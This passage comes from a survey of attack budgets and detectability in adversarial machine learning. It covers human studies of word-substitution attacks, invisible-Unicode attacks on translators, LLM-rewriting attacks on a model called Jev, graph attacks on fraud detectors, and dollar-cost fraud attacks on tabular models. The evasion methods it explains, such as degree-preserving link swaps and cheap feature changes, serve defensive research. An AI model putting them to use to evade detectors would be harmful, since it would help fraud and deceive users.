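*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a much larger test with 378 people, about half recruited through Prolific and the rest through channels such as LinkedIn and universities. The texts were film and business reviews of up to 50 words, altered by nine attacks that replace words. Each person judged five altered and five original texts, one at a time, then compared four altered texts with their originals. The table shows the results overall and for five of the nine attacks.

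| Text | Readers gave the correct label | Readers suspected a computer had altered it | Readers said the attack added grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 40.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 50.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 34.5% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 39.1% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 29.0% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 16.4% |

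Dyrmishi and colleagues emphasise that readers gave 28% of the altered texts the wrong label. But readers also mislabelled 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of that. For TextFooler, the difference from the originals was not statistically significant, and its problem is awkward writing. CLARE and BAE use a language model to suggest words that fit the sentence, and readers noticed fewer new grammar errors in their texts. But a word that fits a sentence can still reverse its meaning, and readers labelled the CLARE and BAE texts only slightly better than chance. Limiting grammar errors therefore doesn't ensure that a text keeps its meaning.

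Changing more words made readers more suspicious but had no measurable effect on whether they gave the right label. The share of words changed seems to be a better measure of how noticeable an attack is than of whether it preserves the label. The comparison between attacks favours FGA because FGA changes at most 20% of the words, while the study included texts with up to 40% changed from most of the other attacks.

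Some of the grammar results reported by Dyrmishi and colleagues are puzzling. People who saw the altered texts without the originals found errors in 38.9% of them, but suspected 44.6% of the texts with errors and 73% of those without. CLARE had the most errors by this count but the fewest when people compared its texts with the originals. These results would make sense if the analysis counted "yes" as an error, when the question was "Does the text respect grammar rules?" and "yes" meant there were none. The side-by-side results come from a different question and would not be affected.

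### Changes that readers cannot see

Dyrmishi and colleagues left out attacks that misspell words, because misspellings are easy to notice and a spelling checker can reverse many of them. But some changes to characters are invisible. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) exploit the difference between the text on a screen and the codes that a computer stores for it. An attacker can insert characters that have no width, or replace a letter with one from another alphabet that looks the same. Control characters can make text appear in a different order from the stored order, or hide characters that the model still processes.

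When Boucher and colleagues replaced the first "a" in "paypal" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, Google Translate translated the word into Russian as the word for "father". In another example, the reader sees "Send money to account 1234", but the French translation gives the account number as 4321. The budget was the number of insertions or replacements, from zero to five. One change significantly impaired vulnerable models, and three made most of them practically useless.

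This budget doesn't measure what a reader would notice, since an attacker can keep adding invisible characters. The title of *Bad Characters* contains 1,000 of them, and removing them would take that many edits, while changing "not" to "now" takes one.

Programs can easily find invisible characters, so developers can delete them before the text reaches the model. Some models are already immune. Invisible characters had no effect on the sentiment classifier Boucher and colleagues tested, probably because its software ignored them or because its training data had contained them. Look-alike letters are harder to handle because Unicode, the standard set of character codes, had nearly 144,000 characters at the time.

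A more general defence is to turn the text into an image and read it back with character-recognition software. This stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most that used look-alike characters. It also lowered a translation system's quality score on ordinary text by 6.2%, because the software sometimes misread the text. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes a real attack with invisible characters, in which phishers got malicious links past Microsoft's filters in late 2018 by putting zero-width characters inside them.

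### Whether a reader has to be fooled

In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue that research on text attacks confuses security with other aims, such as testing how well models work. They recommend using security tasks and starting from what real attackers want. They collected a set of these tasks, Advbench, and built a simple attack from hand-written rules. Film reviews are a poor security task because someone who wants to praise a film can write a positive review.

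Spammers don't usually care whether readers notice odd spelling, as long as the message gets through. *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) calls synonym attacks implausible for spam and social media, because users would need to know the model or have unlimited access to its predictions to find the right words. But readers only need to be able to decipher the message. On this view, limiting visible changes rules out the easiest attacks, as Gilmer and colleagues had argued about images.

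Dyrmishi and colleagues argue the opposite. Fake news and phishing emails have to get past a filter and then convince a person. They cite an attack that got a fake news story past a detector by changing its words, but the new version mentioned a "Donald Hobo", which would give it away to a reader. Changing the words of hate speech also fails if the result no longer reads as hateful. They conclude that existing attacks are impractical wherever people read the text, but add that the right criteria depend on the attacker and the system.

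Both sides are right about some attackers. A phisher needs an unsuspecting reader, whereas someone selling banned goods to willing buyers only needs to be understood. But even for the phisher, the suspicion rates are at best a rough guide. As in the studies of photographs, people were looking for alterations, and they suspected a fifth of the untouched reviews. A phisher can also spend a few minutes reading the altered emails and discard the bad versions before sending any. If readers suspect 60% of an attack's outputs, the other 40% may be enough.

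Researchers still use such measures, even some who adopted Chen and colleagues' tasks. *Q-FAKER* (2025), for example, generates attacks on Advbench without querying the target, and scores them on their similarity to the original, the number of added grammar errors, and how predictable the wording is to a language model.

### Rewriting by language models

A language model can rewrite a whole review in correct, natural English, so grammar is no longer much of an obstacle for the attacker. A good paraphrase may share almost no words with the original, so edit distance and the share of words changed are no longer useful limits. The attacker still has to preserve the meaning, and language models now help to check that too.

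In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several attacks on Jev, a model released in September 2026 that chooses among given answers instead of writing text. They counted how often each attack changed a correct answer. An attack was valid only if two other language models both still gave the original answer when shown the altered text. For comparison, they had a language model paraphrase each text four times without seeing Jev's answers. PromptAttack, also in the table, uses a language model to rewrite a text so that the target model answers wrongly. The success rates are for 98 test cases based on film-review sentences, while the query counts are averages over these and three other kinds of text.

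| Attack | Changed Jev's answer | Also passed the check | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer (changes characters) | 94.9% | 59.2% | 5,756 |
| SememePSO (replaces words) | 64.3% | 13.3% | 2,027 |
| TextFooler (replaces words) | 30.6% | 12.2% | 329 |
| DeepWordBug (changes characters) | 22.4% | 18.4% | 115 |
| PromptAttack (better of two versions) | 8.2% | 6.1% | 16 |
| Four paraphrases | 2.0% | 1.0% | – |

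As in the tests by Morris and colleagues, most of TextFooler's successes disappear when someone checks whether the altered text keeps its meaning. Charmer does much better, but neither method's success rate accounts for whether a person would notice the changes. In a later check of meaning, Lan and colleagues allowed spelling errors that a reader can correct. This standard suits spam better than phishing, because a phishing message usually has to look genuine.

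The check can wrongly reject an altered review that people still read correctly, if the review fools both Jev and one of the two checking models. It can also wrongly accept a garbled sentence that would confuse a person, if the checking models still recover the original answer. To guard against this, Lan and colleagues had people make the final decision on every altered text of this kind in the finished benchmark.

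The paraphrases changed Jev's answer in two of the 98 cases, and one of those two passed the check. Ordinary rewording evidently poses little threat to Jev on these reviews, but an attacker could test each version and ask for another if it failed. PromptAttack, which uses feedback from the target, had half TextFooler's rate of valid successes and made about a twentieth as many queries.

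## Citation and review networks: adding and removing links

A review site can judge a review by its wording, and also by what else the same account has posted or whether the product received many similar ratings in one month. Data of this kind form a network, which researchers call a graph, made up of items (nodes) and the connections between them (links). In a citation network, the nodes are papers, and two papers have a link if one cites the other. Each node also has features, such as the words in a paper's abstract.

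In node classification, a model uses the labels of some nodes to predict the rest, for example the topics of papers or whether reviews are fake. A graph neural network does this by repeatedly combining each node's numbers with those of its neighbours, the nodes linked to it. After two rounds, the result for a node depends on its neighbours and on their neighbours. This usually helps, because papers tend to cite others on the same topic. It also lets an attacker change the model's prediction for one node by altering a different one.

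### Counting changes

The usual budget is a count. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, wrote it as

Σ |A′ᵤᵥ − Aᵤᵥ| + Σ |X′ᵤᵢ − Xᵤᵢ| ≤ Δ

Aᵤᵥ is 1 if nodes u and v have a link and 0 if they don't. Xᵤᵢ is 1 if node u has feature i, and the primes mark the attacker's version. Every change counts as 1, as under the ℓ0 norm for photographs, so an attacker with a budget of Δ = 10 could add six links, remove three and insert one word into an abstract.

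For attacks on a whole network, researchers usually state Δ as a percentage of the existing links. A budget of 5% in a network with 5,000 links allows 250 edits, which the attacker can spread across the network or use entirely on the links of a single node.

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, used percentage budgets for Metattack, an attack designed to make a model misclassify as many nodes as possible. The attacker alters the network before the model trains on it, without knowing which model that will be. The table shows the error rates of a standard graph neural network on two citation networks and a network of political blogs.

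| Network | Links | No attack | 1% of links | 5% of links | 10% of links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 7,981 | 16.6% | 17.0% | 24.5% | 34.5% |
| CiteSeer | 3,757 | 28.5% | 29.2% | 34.6% | 38.6% |
| PolBlogs | 16,714 | 6.4% | 11.4% | 22.5% | 26.1% |

On CiteSeer, 5% is about 188 edits, which was enough to make the network model less accurate than a simple model that uses the abstracts but not the links.

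Counting edits treats them all alike, although some are much harder to make than others. Authors can add citations to their own manuscripts, but they can't remove one from somebody else's published paper. On Cora-ML, about 81% of Metattack's edits added links and 19% removed them, and a real attacker might be unable to make the removals.

Changing a link also counts the same as changing a word. When Zügner and Günnemann let Metattack change both on CiteSeer with a 10% budget, the error rate was 37.2%, slightly lower than the 38.6% from changing links alone. They attribute this to the equal cost, since they expect a changed link to do more damage than a changed word, and suggest that future work give the two different costs. But an attacker who chooses well should do at least as well with more options. Metattack picks one edit at a time by its estimated effect, so it may have picked badly,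 and the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

### Nettack and the degree test

Nettack, a 2018 attack by Zügner and colleagues, targets one node at a time. Its budget is the target's number of links plus two, because nodes with many links are harder to attack. For a paper with five links, the budget is seven changes.

Nettack also requires every change to involve a node that the attacker controls. In a direct attack, the attacker controls the target itself, while in an influencer attack they control only other nodes, which in the experiments were five of the target's neighbours. The standard graph neural network correctly classified 90% of the targets on Cora-ML before an attack. With the same budget for both attacks, this fell to 67% after an influencer attack and 1% after a direct one. Even the direct attacker has more freedom than most real ones, because they can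 link the target to any node in the network, whereas on a social network the other person would have to accept the request.

Zügner and colleagues thought that a limit on the number of changes was not enough to keep an attack hidden. People can look at a photograph, but nobody can look at a network of thousands of nodes and see whether it is normal. They therefore added a test based on degree, which is a node's number of links. In many real networks, most nodes have few links and a handful have very many, roughly following a power law:

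share of nodes with d links ∝ d^(−α)

The larger α is, the rarer the well-connected nodes are. The test estimates α from the n nodes that have at least d_min links:

α ≈ 1 + n / Σ log(dᵢ / (d_min − ½))

It does this for the original network, for the altered one, and for both sets of degrees together. It then measures how much better two separate power laws fit the data than a single shared one:

Λ = 2 × (log-likelihood of the two separate fits − log-likelihood of the shared fit)

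The log-likelihood measures how well a curve fits the data. If one power law describes both networks equally well, Λ is close to zero. Statisticians normally conclude that the two differ only if Λ exceeds 3.84, which happens by chance 5% of the time. Nettack rejects any change that brings Λ to about 0.004 or more. This threshold sounds extremely strict, because two independent samples from the same power law would fail the test 95% of the time.

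But the altered network isn't an independent sample. It is the original with a few changes, so Λ starts at zero and rises slowly. Besides the number of nodes in the test, Λ depends only on the sum of the logarithms of their degrees. Suppose the test includes 2,810 nodes, the number in Cora-ML, and α is 2. By a rough calculation, the sum can then change by about 4.7 before the test rejects the network. If an attacker gives a paper with five links seven new ones, all to papers that also have five, the sum rises by

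log(12/5) + 7 × log(6/5) ≈ 2.2

The target has more than doubled its number of links, and the attacker has used only about half of what the test allows.

A second test covers the features. The attacker may always remove a word from an abstract, but may add one only if it has appeared elsewhere alongside enough of the words already there. For an abstract with a set of words S, a new word i gets the score

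p(i) = (1/|S|) × Σ 1/dⱼ, summed over the words j in S that have appeared with i

Here dⱼ is the number of different words that have appeared alongside j, so very common words count for little. To pass, a new word must score more than half the highest possible score for that abstract. Suppose an abstract contains only "Bayesian", which has appeared with 20 other words, and "inference", which has appeared with 50. The highest possible score is 0.035. A new word that has appeared only with "Bayesian" scores 0.025 and passes, while one that has appeared only with "inference" scores 0.01 and fails.

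Without this test, Nettack added "david" to papers on neural networks and "chemical" to papers on probabilistic models. With it, the words most often added to papers on neural networks included "probabilistic" and "Bayesian". These are less odd, but the test checks pairs of words, not whether the abstract still makes sense.

### Objections to the degree test

Zügner and Günnemann ran Metattack on CiteSeer with and without the degree test and found that the test "does not significantly limit" the damage. They concluded that researchers should always apply it, because it makes attacks harder to notice without weakening them much. The same result could equally mean that the test misses most of what an attacker does.

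An attacker can avoid the test completely. Suppose paper A is linked to B, and C to D. The attacker removes both links and adds A–D and C–B. All four papers still have the same number of links, so Λ is exactly zero however many times the attacker repeats the swap. Each swap uses four edits from the budget, but no test based on degrees can detect it.

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022), left the degree test out of their own attacks because they considered it arbitrary. Chen, Yang and colleagues, in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022), pointed out that shuffling the features among the nodes would not change the degree distribution. In a citation network, every paper would keep its citations but have another paper's abstract. Chen, Yang and colleagues proposed comparing each node's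 features with those of its neighbours instead.

Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, tested this proposal and three other measures. Nettack's measure and one other compare degrees, and the third compares clustering, the extent to which a node's neighbours have links to each other. The attacker generated four times as many edits as the budget allowed, then kept those that changed the measure least. This lowered the noticeability scores by 64% to 100%, while the damage to the model's accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. For two of the measures, including Nettack's, the damage increased.

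The measures also missed attacks of ordinary size. On the Cora citation network, the scores of these selected attacks stayed near zero until the added links reached between 5% and 12% of the original number. No measure found a statistically significant difference until the figure passed 10%, so none of the four would detect an attack with the usual 5% budget. However, Jo and colleagues used the ordinary 5% significance level, and Nettack's threshold is about a thousand times lower, so this second result is less informative about Nettack's test than the first.

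### Scoring each link

Jo and colleagues argue that these measures fail because they summarise the whole network, and propose one that examines individual links. Their measure, HideNSeek, first trains a model to distinguish links in the attacked network from random pairs of unlinked nodes. The model uses the network's structure, a reconstruction of that structure, and the similarity between the two nodes' features. The false links aren't labelled, so during training the model repeatedly sets aside the links that look least plausible.

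The noticeability score is the chance that a randomly chosen false link looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. Because the score compares one false link with one genuine link, it doesn't automatically fall when the attacker adds fewer links.

The table shows scores for Metattack with a 10% budget, on two citation networks and two networks of Wikipedia pages. The first two rows show simple alternatives that evaluate a link by the degrees of its two nodes or by the similarity of their words.

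| Method | Cora | CiteSeer | Chameleon pages | Squirrel pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees | 0.549 | 0.461 | 0.950 | 0.969 |
| Similarity of words | 0.840 | 0.886 | 0.554 | 0.454 |
| HideNSeek's model | 0.894 | 0.893 | 0.963 | 0.970 |

On the citation networks, comparing the words in two abstracts works nearly as well as the trained model, because Metattack mostly links papers on different topics. Degrees are almost useless there, which is a further reason to doubt Nettack's test. On the Wikipedia networks, degrees are much more useful than words. With the trained model, nobody has to know in advance which clue will work. Across five attacks and six networks, it came first in 23 of 28 cases against eleven alternatives.

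It is also harder to evade. When Jo and colleagues again had an attacker select the least noticeable edits, HideNSeek's score generally fell by less than those of the older measures, and it stayed well above zero even when the attacker added links equal to only 2% of those already in the network. But this attacker was choosing from ready-made edits. One who designed edits to evade HideNSeek from the start might do better, as the ℓ1 attacks on photographs did when they accounted for a cap throughout the search.

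A defender may also be unable to clean up the network even when the score is high. Cora has 5,278 links, so an attacker with a 2% budget adds about 106. With a score near 0.89, a threshold that catches three-quarters of the false links would also flag roughly 15% of the genuine ones. The defender would have to check nearly 900 flagged links to find about 80 false ones.

### When the correct answer changes

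A budget is also supposed to keep the correct answer the same, but limiting the number of changed links may not ensure this. Nettack's budget lets an attacker remove every link a node has and add two new ones. If links are a large part of the evidence about a node, little of the original evidence remains.

Suppose there are two equally common topics, and each link from a paper has an 80% chance of going to a paper on the same topic. If a paper has three links, all to topic A, the odds are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1 that it belongs to A. Nettack's budget for this paper is five changes. If the attacker removes the three links and adds two to topic B, the odds become 16 to 1 in favour of B. A perfect classifier using only the links would now assign the paper to B, so it seems unfair to count the same prediction by a neural network as a mistake.

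Gosch and colleagues (2023) studied this problem on artificial networks, where the rule that generated the links is known and a best possible classifier exists. This let them check whether an attack had changed that classifier's answer. Jo and colleagues object that real networks have no such classifier, which makes the method hard to use on them.

How much this matters depends on the attack. False citations don't change what a paper is about, and its abstract is still available, so the original label remains correct even if the links suggest another. Similarly, a fraudster who removes every link to other fraudsters is still a fraudster. Both attacks succeed by corrupting the data, and even a better model couldn't recover the correct label from the links alone.

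### New accounts instead of new links

Most attackers can't edit the links between other people's accounts because changing existing parts of a network requires privileged access, but anyone can open accounts and post from them. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2025) makes this point and studies gangs that add new nodes to make their existing fraud look honest. The nodes were reviews in one dataset, news articles in another and medical insurance claims in a third.

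This attacker has two budgets, one for new nodes and one for the links attached to them:

new nodes = ρ × min(B, average B), rounded, and at least 1

links per new node = min(d, ξ × average degree in the network), rounded, and at least 1

B is the number of nodes in the gang plus all their neighbours, and d is the average degree of the gang's own nodes. The link budget is the number of new nodes times the links per new node, and the attacker can divide the links unevenly. The researchers choose ρ (rho) and ξ (xi) for each dataset.

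Choi and colleagues reason that a gang with more connections has more resources, so its budget should be larger. They count each neighbour once because members of a gang often share neighbours, and adding up each member's links would make the budget too large. They set upper limits because a very large attack would be easy and noticeable.

For example, a gang of five fake reviews on the review site Yelp might have 400 nodes, counting neighbours, with an average degree of 60. If ρ is 0.05 and ξ is 0.5, the gang may add 20 new reviews with 60 links each, or 1,200 links in all. The actual average limits were similarly high.

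| Dataset | ρ | ξ | Average gang in the test set | Average new nodes | Average new links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles (GossipCop-S) | 0.05 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 52 | 2,356 |
| Yelp reviews (YelpChi) | 0.05 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 25 | 2,120 |
| Insurance claims (LifeIns) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 19 | 130 |

A typical Yelp gang thus posts about 25 new reviews to hide five. This is worthwhile only if the five reviews earn enough, and the budget doesn't include those earnings. The insurance gangs get the highest ρ, although a false medical claim surely takes more work than a false review and may need a doctor's help.

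A link also means something different in each dataset. Two Yelp reviews have a link if they come from the same user, give the same product the same star rating, or concern the same product in the same month. One review of a popular product can therefore create dozens of links without extra effort. A spammer can't choose these links individually, but the attack by Choi and colleagues does, so some of its new reviews may have combinations of links that no real review could have. Two news articles have a link only if multiple users have shared both, so each new link there might require several accounts.

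The gangs attacked three detectors designed to catch fraudsters who hide among honest users. They had no access to these detectors and planned their attacks using an ordinary graph neural network instead. The table shows the share of the gangs' fraud that each detector missed, before and after the attack.

| Detector | News articles | Yelp reviews | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 48% → 88% | 30% → 56% | 16% → 19% |
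| PC-GNN | 56% → 89% | 59% → 94% | 16% → 20% |
| GAGA | 22% → 41% | 28% → 30% | 16% → 27% |

After the attack on the news data, CARE-GNN missed 99% of the fake articles from gangs with B above 1,000, but only 59% of those from gangs with B of 10 or less. Choi and colleagues conclude that large gangs are a particular threat. They may well be right, but much of the difference could come from the budget, because the formula gives the smallest gangs one new article each and the largest at least 50. An experiment that gave both groups the same number of new articles would separate the effect of gang size from that of the budget.

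### A price for each kind of link

Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim (2026), in *When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?*, replace the count of links with prices. For each kind of link r, the attacker pays c⁺ to add one and c⁻ to remove one:

Σ (cᵣ⁺ × links added + cᵣ⁻ × links removed) ≤ B

B is now the attacker's budget for each fraudulent node. This is similar to the spam researchers' cost for each changed word, except that adding and removing links have different costs. The attacker can remove only links to other fraudulent nodes.

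Removing a link here means avoiding it. A spammer can't unlink two reviews once both have been posted from one account, but can avoid the link by posting the second from a new account. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim consider one scenario in which it is easy to use new accounts, cards and wordings, and another in which checks on identity or text make it hard. They apply both scenarios to Yelp reviews, Amazon reviewers and S-FFSD, a simulated set of card payments.

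| Data | What two linked nodes share | Cheap scenario: add / remove | Strict scenario: add / remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| YelpChi | User | 2 / 0.5 | 25 / 25 |
| YelpChi | Product and month, or product and rating | 1 / 4 | 1 / 4 |
| Amazon | Similar review text | 1 / 0.5 | 8 / 8 |
| Amazon | Product | 1 / 4 | 1 / 4 |
| Amazon | Rating given in the same week | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| S-FFSD | Card | 2 / 0.5 | 25 / 25 |
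| S-FFSD | Merchant, location or type of payment | 1 / 4 | 1 / 4 |

The costs depend on what the attacker wants. A spammer promoting a restaurant can easily review it in a given month, but avoiding every month in which accomplices have posted would slow the campaign down. The units are arbitrary, so doubling every cost and the budget leaves the same attacks within budget.

In the cheap scenario on YelpChi, an attacker with a budget of 2 can add one link between reviews by the same user, remove four such links, or add two links between reviews of the same product. In the strict scenario, an attacker with a budget of 20 can add 20 same-product links but can't add or remove even one same-user link.

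Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim compared fraud detectors that use links with similar ones that don't. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random fraudulent node as more suspicious than a random honest one. The attacker knows the detector and edits the links of every fraudulent node in the test.

| Data and type of detector | Without links | With links, no attack | Cheap scenario, budget 2 | Strict scenario, budget 20 |
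|---|---|---|---|---|
| YelpChi, neural network | 0.836 | 0.915 | 0.043 | 0.639 |
| YelpChi, decision trees | 0.935 | 0.960 | 0.442 | 0.924 |
| Amazon, neural network | 0.975 | 0.976 | 0.739 | 0.594 |
| Amazon, decision trees | 0.977 | 0.986 | 0.971 | 0.951 |
| S-FFSD, neural network | 0.788 | 0.878 | 0.325 | 0.143 |
| S-FFSD, decision trees | 0.845 | 0.869 | 0.551 | 0.385 |

With no attack, links help every detector, though they barely help the neural network on Amazon. Under attack, every detector that uses links does worse than its counterpart without them. The neural network on YelpChi ranks almost every fraudulent review as less suspicious than almost every honest one. The last two columns differ in budget as well as prices, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of stricter checks.

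The comparison also favours the detectors that don't use links, because this attacker never changes a node's features and so can't lower their scores. Real spammers can reword their reviews and vary their ratings. A fairer test would assign a cost to those changes too, as Zügner and Günnemann had suggested.

Easily added links do the most damage to a node that has few links of the same kind. These detectors average over a node's neighbours separately for each kind of link, so an added neighbour makes up 1/26 of the average for a review that already has 25 neighbours of that kind, and all of it for a review that has none. On YelpChi, 82% of fraudulent reviews have no same-user link, so the spammer can supply all the evidence of that kind by posting from an account with one honest-looking review.

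A detector can respond by ignoring same-user links unless a review has at least two. In the cheap scenario, a spammer with no such links would then have to spend 4 instead of 2, which exceeds the budget. With a minimum chosen on separate data, this kind of rule improved the score by up to 0.021 on YelpChi and up to 0.061 for same-card links on S-FFSD. It helped with only two of the 17 kinds of link tested, and it didn't help when the attacker's budget was large enough to reach the minimum.

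Prices can also help a platform decide which kinds of link to make harder to manipulate. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim divided the damage that one edit does to the detector by the price of the edit, and recommended protecting the kind of link with the highest ratio. This was the best choice in 15 of 16 cases, whereas an analysis that gave every edit the same price was right in at most seven. Most of these cases were artificial networks, and all used a simple linear detector. When the detector used decision trees, the recommendation was best on only two of five networks. In 85% of the tests with linear detectors, protecting a single kind of link didn't change the budget the attacker needed, because the cheapest attack didn't depend on that kind of link.

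All of this rests on invented prices. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim describe their prices as scenarios and state that "no cost was estimated from operational data". They varied the prices widely, and detectors trained without regard to attacks remained fragile across most of the range. But a defender choosing which links to trust needs at least rough estimates of the actual prices.

They also tested what happens when the defender's prices are wrong, using random errors that were a factor of two or more about half the time. In 11 of 40 trials, a defender who relied on these estimates did worse than one who ignored links, in one case by 0.673. The harmful errors made cheap links look expensive. Assuming the lowest plausible prices prevented nearly all of these failures, which fits the argument by Kireev and colleagues that it is safer to estimate costs low. But a defender who did this gained nothing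 on average from using the network. The price of a new account should be among the easiest to find out, since sellers openly advertise bot accounts.

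## Card fraud, loan applications and bot accounts: costs in dollars

Stolen payment cards and bot accounts are for sale, so a study of fraud can try to state the attack budget in dollars. Kireev and colleagues did this for three kinds of model. One detects fraudulent card payments, one predicts which home-loan applicants will default, and one identifies Twitter bots. All three use tabular data, with a row for each payment, applicant or account and columns that can hold numbers or categories.

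### Why distance fails for a table

The columns of a fraud table don't share a single scale the way pixels do. Software usually converts a category into numbers by giving each possible value its own column, with a 1 for the value that applies and a 0 for the rest. With two kinds of phone, Android becomes (1, 0) and iPhone becomes (0, 1). The change from one to the other has an ℓ∞ norm of 1 and an ℓ1 norm of 2, and so does the change from a debit card to a credit card. But a fraudster can fake the phone with software, while changing the card means getting another one.

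For numerical features, the distance depends on the units. Raising a payment from $200 to $201 is a change of 1 in dollars and 100 in cents. Rescaling every column to run from 0 to 1 removes the units, but the distance then depends on the largest payment in the data. If that payment is $10,000, going from $200 to $2,000 gets the fraudster ten times the money but is a change of only 0.18, less than a fifth of the change from Android to iPhone under the ℓ∞ norm.

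### Prices for payments, loans and bots

Kireev and colleagues replace distance with a sum of prices, one for each feature:

c(x, x′) = c₁(x₁, x₁′) + c₂(x₂, x₂′) + … + cₙ(xₙ, xₙ′)

This cost model resembles the linear cost used for spam, but the price of a change can depend on both the old value and the new one, and an increase can cost more than a decrease. In the main experiments, the attacker can't change the gain, which is the payment amount, the loan size or the bot's number of followers.

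| Detector | Change | Price | Where the price comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Device type | $0.10 | Assumed; software can fake it |
| Card payments | Email domain | $0.20 | Assumed; takes a new email address |
| Card payments | Card type | $20 | Darknet price of a card |
| Home loans | Day or hour of application | $0.10 | Assumed; almost no effort |
| Home loans | Income | $1 per extra $1 | Assumed |
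| Home loans | Phone details | $10 | Darknet price of a SIM card |
| Home loans | Car or property ownership, job, address | $100 | Assumed; papers changed temporarily |
| Home loans | Education, family status | $1,000 | Assumed; forgery or a permanent change |
| Home loans | Outside credit score | $10,000 per step | Assumed |
| Twitter bots | Likes or retweets per tweet | $0.025 | Estimated from darknet prices |
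| Twitter bots | Tweets or replies | $2 | Estimated from darknet prices |

Changing the card and the email domain costs $20.20. On a $200 payment, this leaves the fraudster with $179.80. On a $15 payment, the fraudster loses $5.20, so one who wants a profit won't attempt it. However, in the model, every payment is a separate attack. If the new card works for ten payments of $15, the same $20.20 brings in $150.

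Credit scores need a different formula. In "piggybacking", someone with a poor credit history pays someone with a good one to share their credit. Kireev and colleagues put scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that the donor has a perfect score. Each step then moves the applicant's score halfway to 1, so the number of steps from x to x′ is

n = log₂((1 − x) / (1 − x′))

Raising a score from 0.5 to 0.75 takes one step and costs $10,000, while raising it to 0.9375 takes three steps and costs $30,000. Going from 0.9 to 0.95 also costs $10,000, although that increase is a fifth the size of the one from 0.5 to 0.75. Kireev and colleagues concede that this cost model isn't fully realistic, because they can't know exactly how credit agencies calculate scores.

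### Buying the largest change per dollar

The attack starts with the original row and tries every permitted change to a single feature. It sends each new version to the model and keeps the one with the highest value of

(rise in the model's score for the wrong answer) / (price of the change)

It then repeats the process from the new version until the model's answer changes or the attacker can't afford anything else.

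Suppose a model gives a fraudulent payment a 20% chance of being legitimate, and approves payments above 50%. Faking the device costs $0.10 and would raise the score to 26%, a new email domain costs $0.20 and would raise it to 30%, and a different card costs $20 and would raise it to 55%. The gain per dollar is 60 percentage points for the device, 50 for the email domain and 1.75 for the card, so the search changes the device first and then the email domain. If the score is still below 50%, it also buys the card, for a total of $20.30, although the card alone would have been enough at $20.

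In the tests on card payments, attacks against a neural network cost 3% more on average than the cheapest ones that worked. Across all three types of model tested, the median attack cost no more than necessary, but a few cost over 100 times the minimum.

Averaged over the three models, the attack succeeded on 45% of payments with a budget of $10 and 57% with a budget of $30. A card costs more than $10, so the attacks on those 45% changed only the device or email domain, for $0.30 or less. Most of the vulnerability therefore came from features that cost almost nothing to change. Kireev and colleagues also report 68% for an unlimited budget, which is puzzling because $30 already pays for all three changes.

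Nearly every attempt against the neural network succeeded, with an average profit of $125. A real fraudster would probably make less, because this figure counts the full payment as income, although stolen goods usually sell at a discount. It also leaves out the cost of queries. The attacker needs the model's numerical score for every version of the payment, but a fraudster at a checkout sees only whether the payment goes through. Each test is also another attempted payment that could get the card blocked.

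The estimates of gains in the other two datasets are even rougher. Successful attacks on the loan models earned $400,000 to $600,000 on average, assuming the borrower never repays anything. For the bots, Kireev and colleagues subtract a cost in dollars from a number of followers, which implicitly values each follower at $1. At that value, disguising a bot paid for itself in only 22% of cases, though 80% of bots could evade detection with a budget of $1,000.

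### Training for a budget or for a profit

Kireev and colleagues then used adversarial training to make the models more resistant. Their search is too slow to run thousands of times during training, so they used a faster approximation that allows partial changes from one category to another. For example, a simulated attacker with $10 can move halfway from a debit card to a credit card. A real attacker with $10 can buy only the same changes as one with $1, but in training the attacker with $10 can make larger changes.

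When the defender trained for a fixed budget, attackers made substantial profits only if they spent more than the defender had assumed. This training worked less well against attackers who had no fixed budget and spent more on more valuable targets. On the loan data, it gave little protection against them, and in some cases their average profit rose.

Despite that rise, the attacker may not have earned more in total, because the average covers only successful attacks. Suppose nine attacks earn $100,000 each and one earns $1 million. A defence that blocks the nine smaller attacks raises the average profit from $190,000 to $1 million, but cuts the total almost in half. Even so, a lender would want to stop the largest fraud first, and a fixed budget gives that fraud no priority.

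The alternative is to train the model with a separate attack budget for each row, equal to the gain from that row minus τ, the profit the attacker wants. With τ at $50, the model learns to resist up to $150 of changes to a $200 payment, and training leaves out attacks on a $15 one. On the card data, attackers then succeeded only if they accepted less profit than the defender assumed. On the loan data, even a τ of $1 million reduced the attack success rate by 40% without lowering accuracy. This training also helped against attackers with a fixed budget, so Kireev and colleagues recommend it when the defender doesn't know which kind of attacker to expect.

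The results were less predictable when the attacker could also change the payment amount. Every model trained to resist attacks still did better than one without that training, but some trained against weaker attackers resisted better than those trained against stronger ones. The test also counted each $1 added to the payment as a $1 cost to the attacker, so raising the amount brought no extra profit, even though with a stolen card the extra money comes from somebody else.

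A simpler defence is to ignore every feature the attacker can change. The table shows how this affects accuracy when there is no attack.

| Detector | All features | Without the changeable features | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Card payments | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
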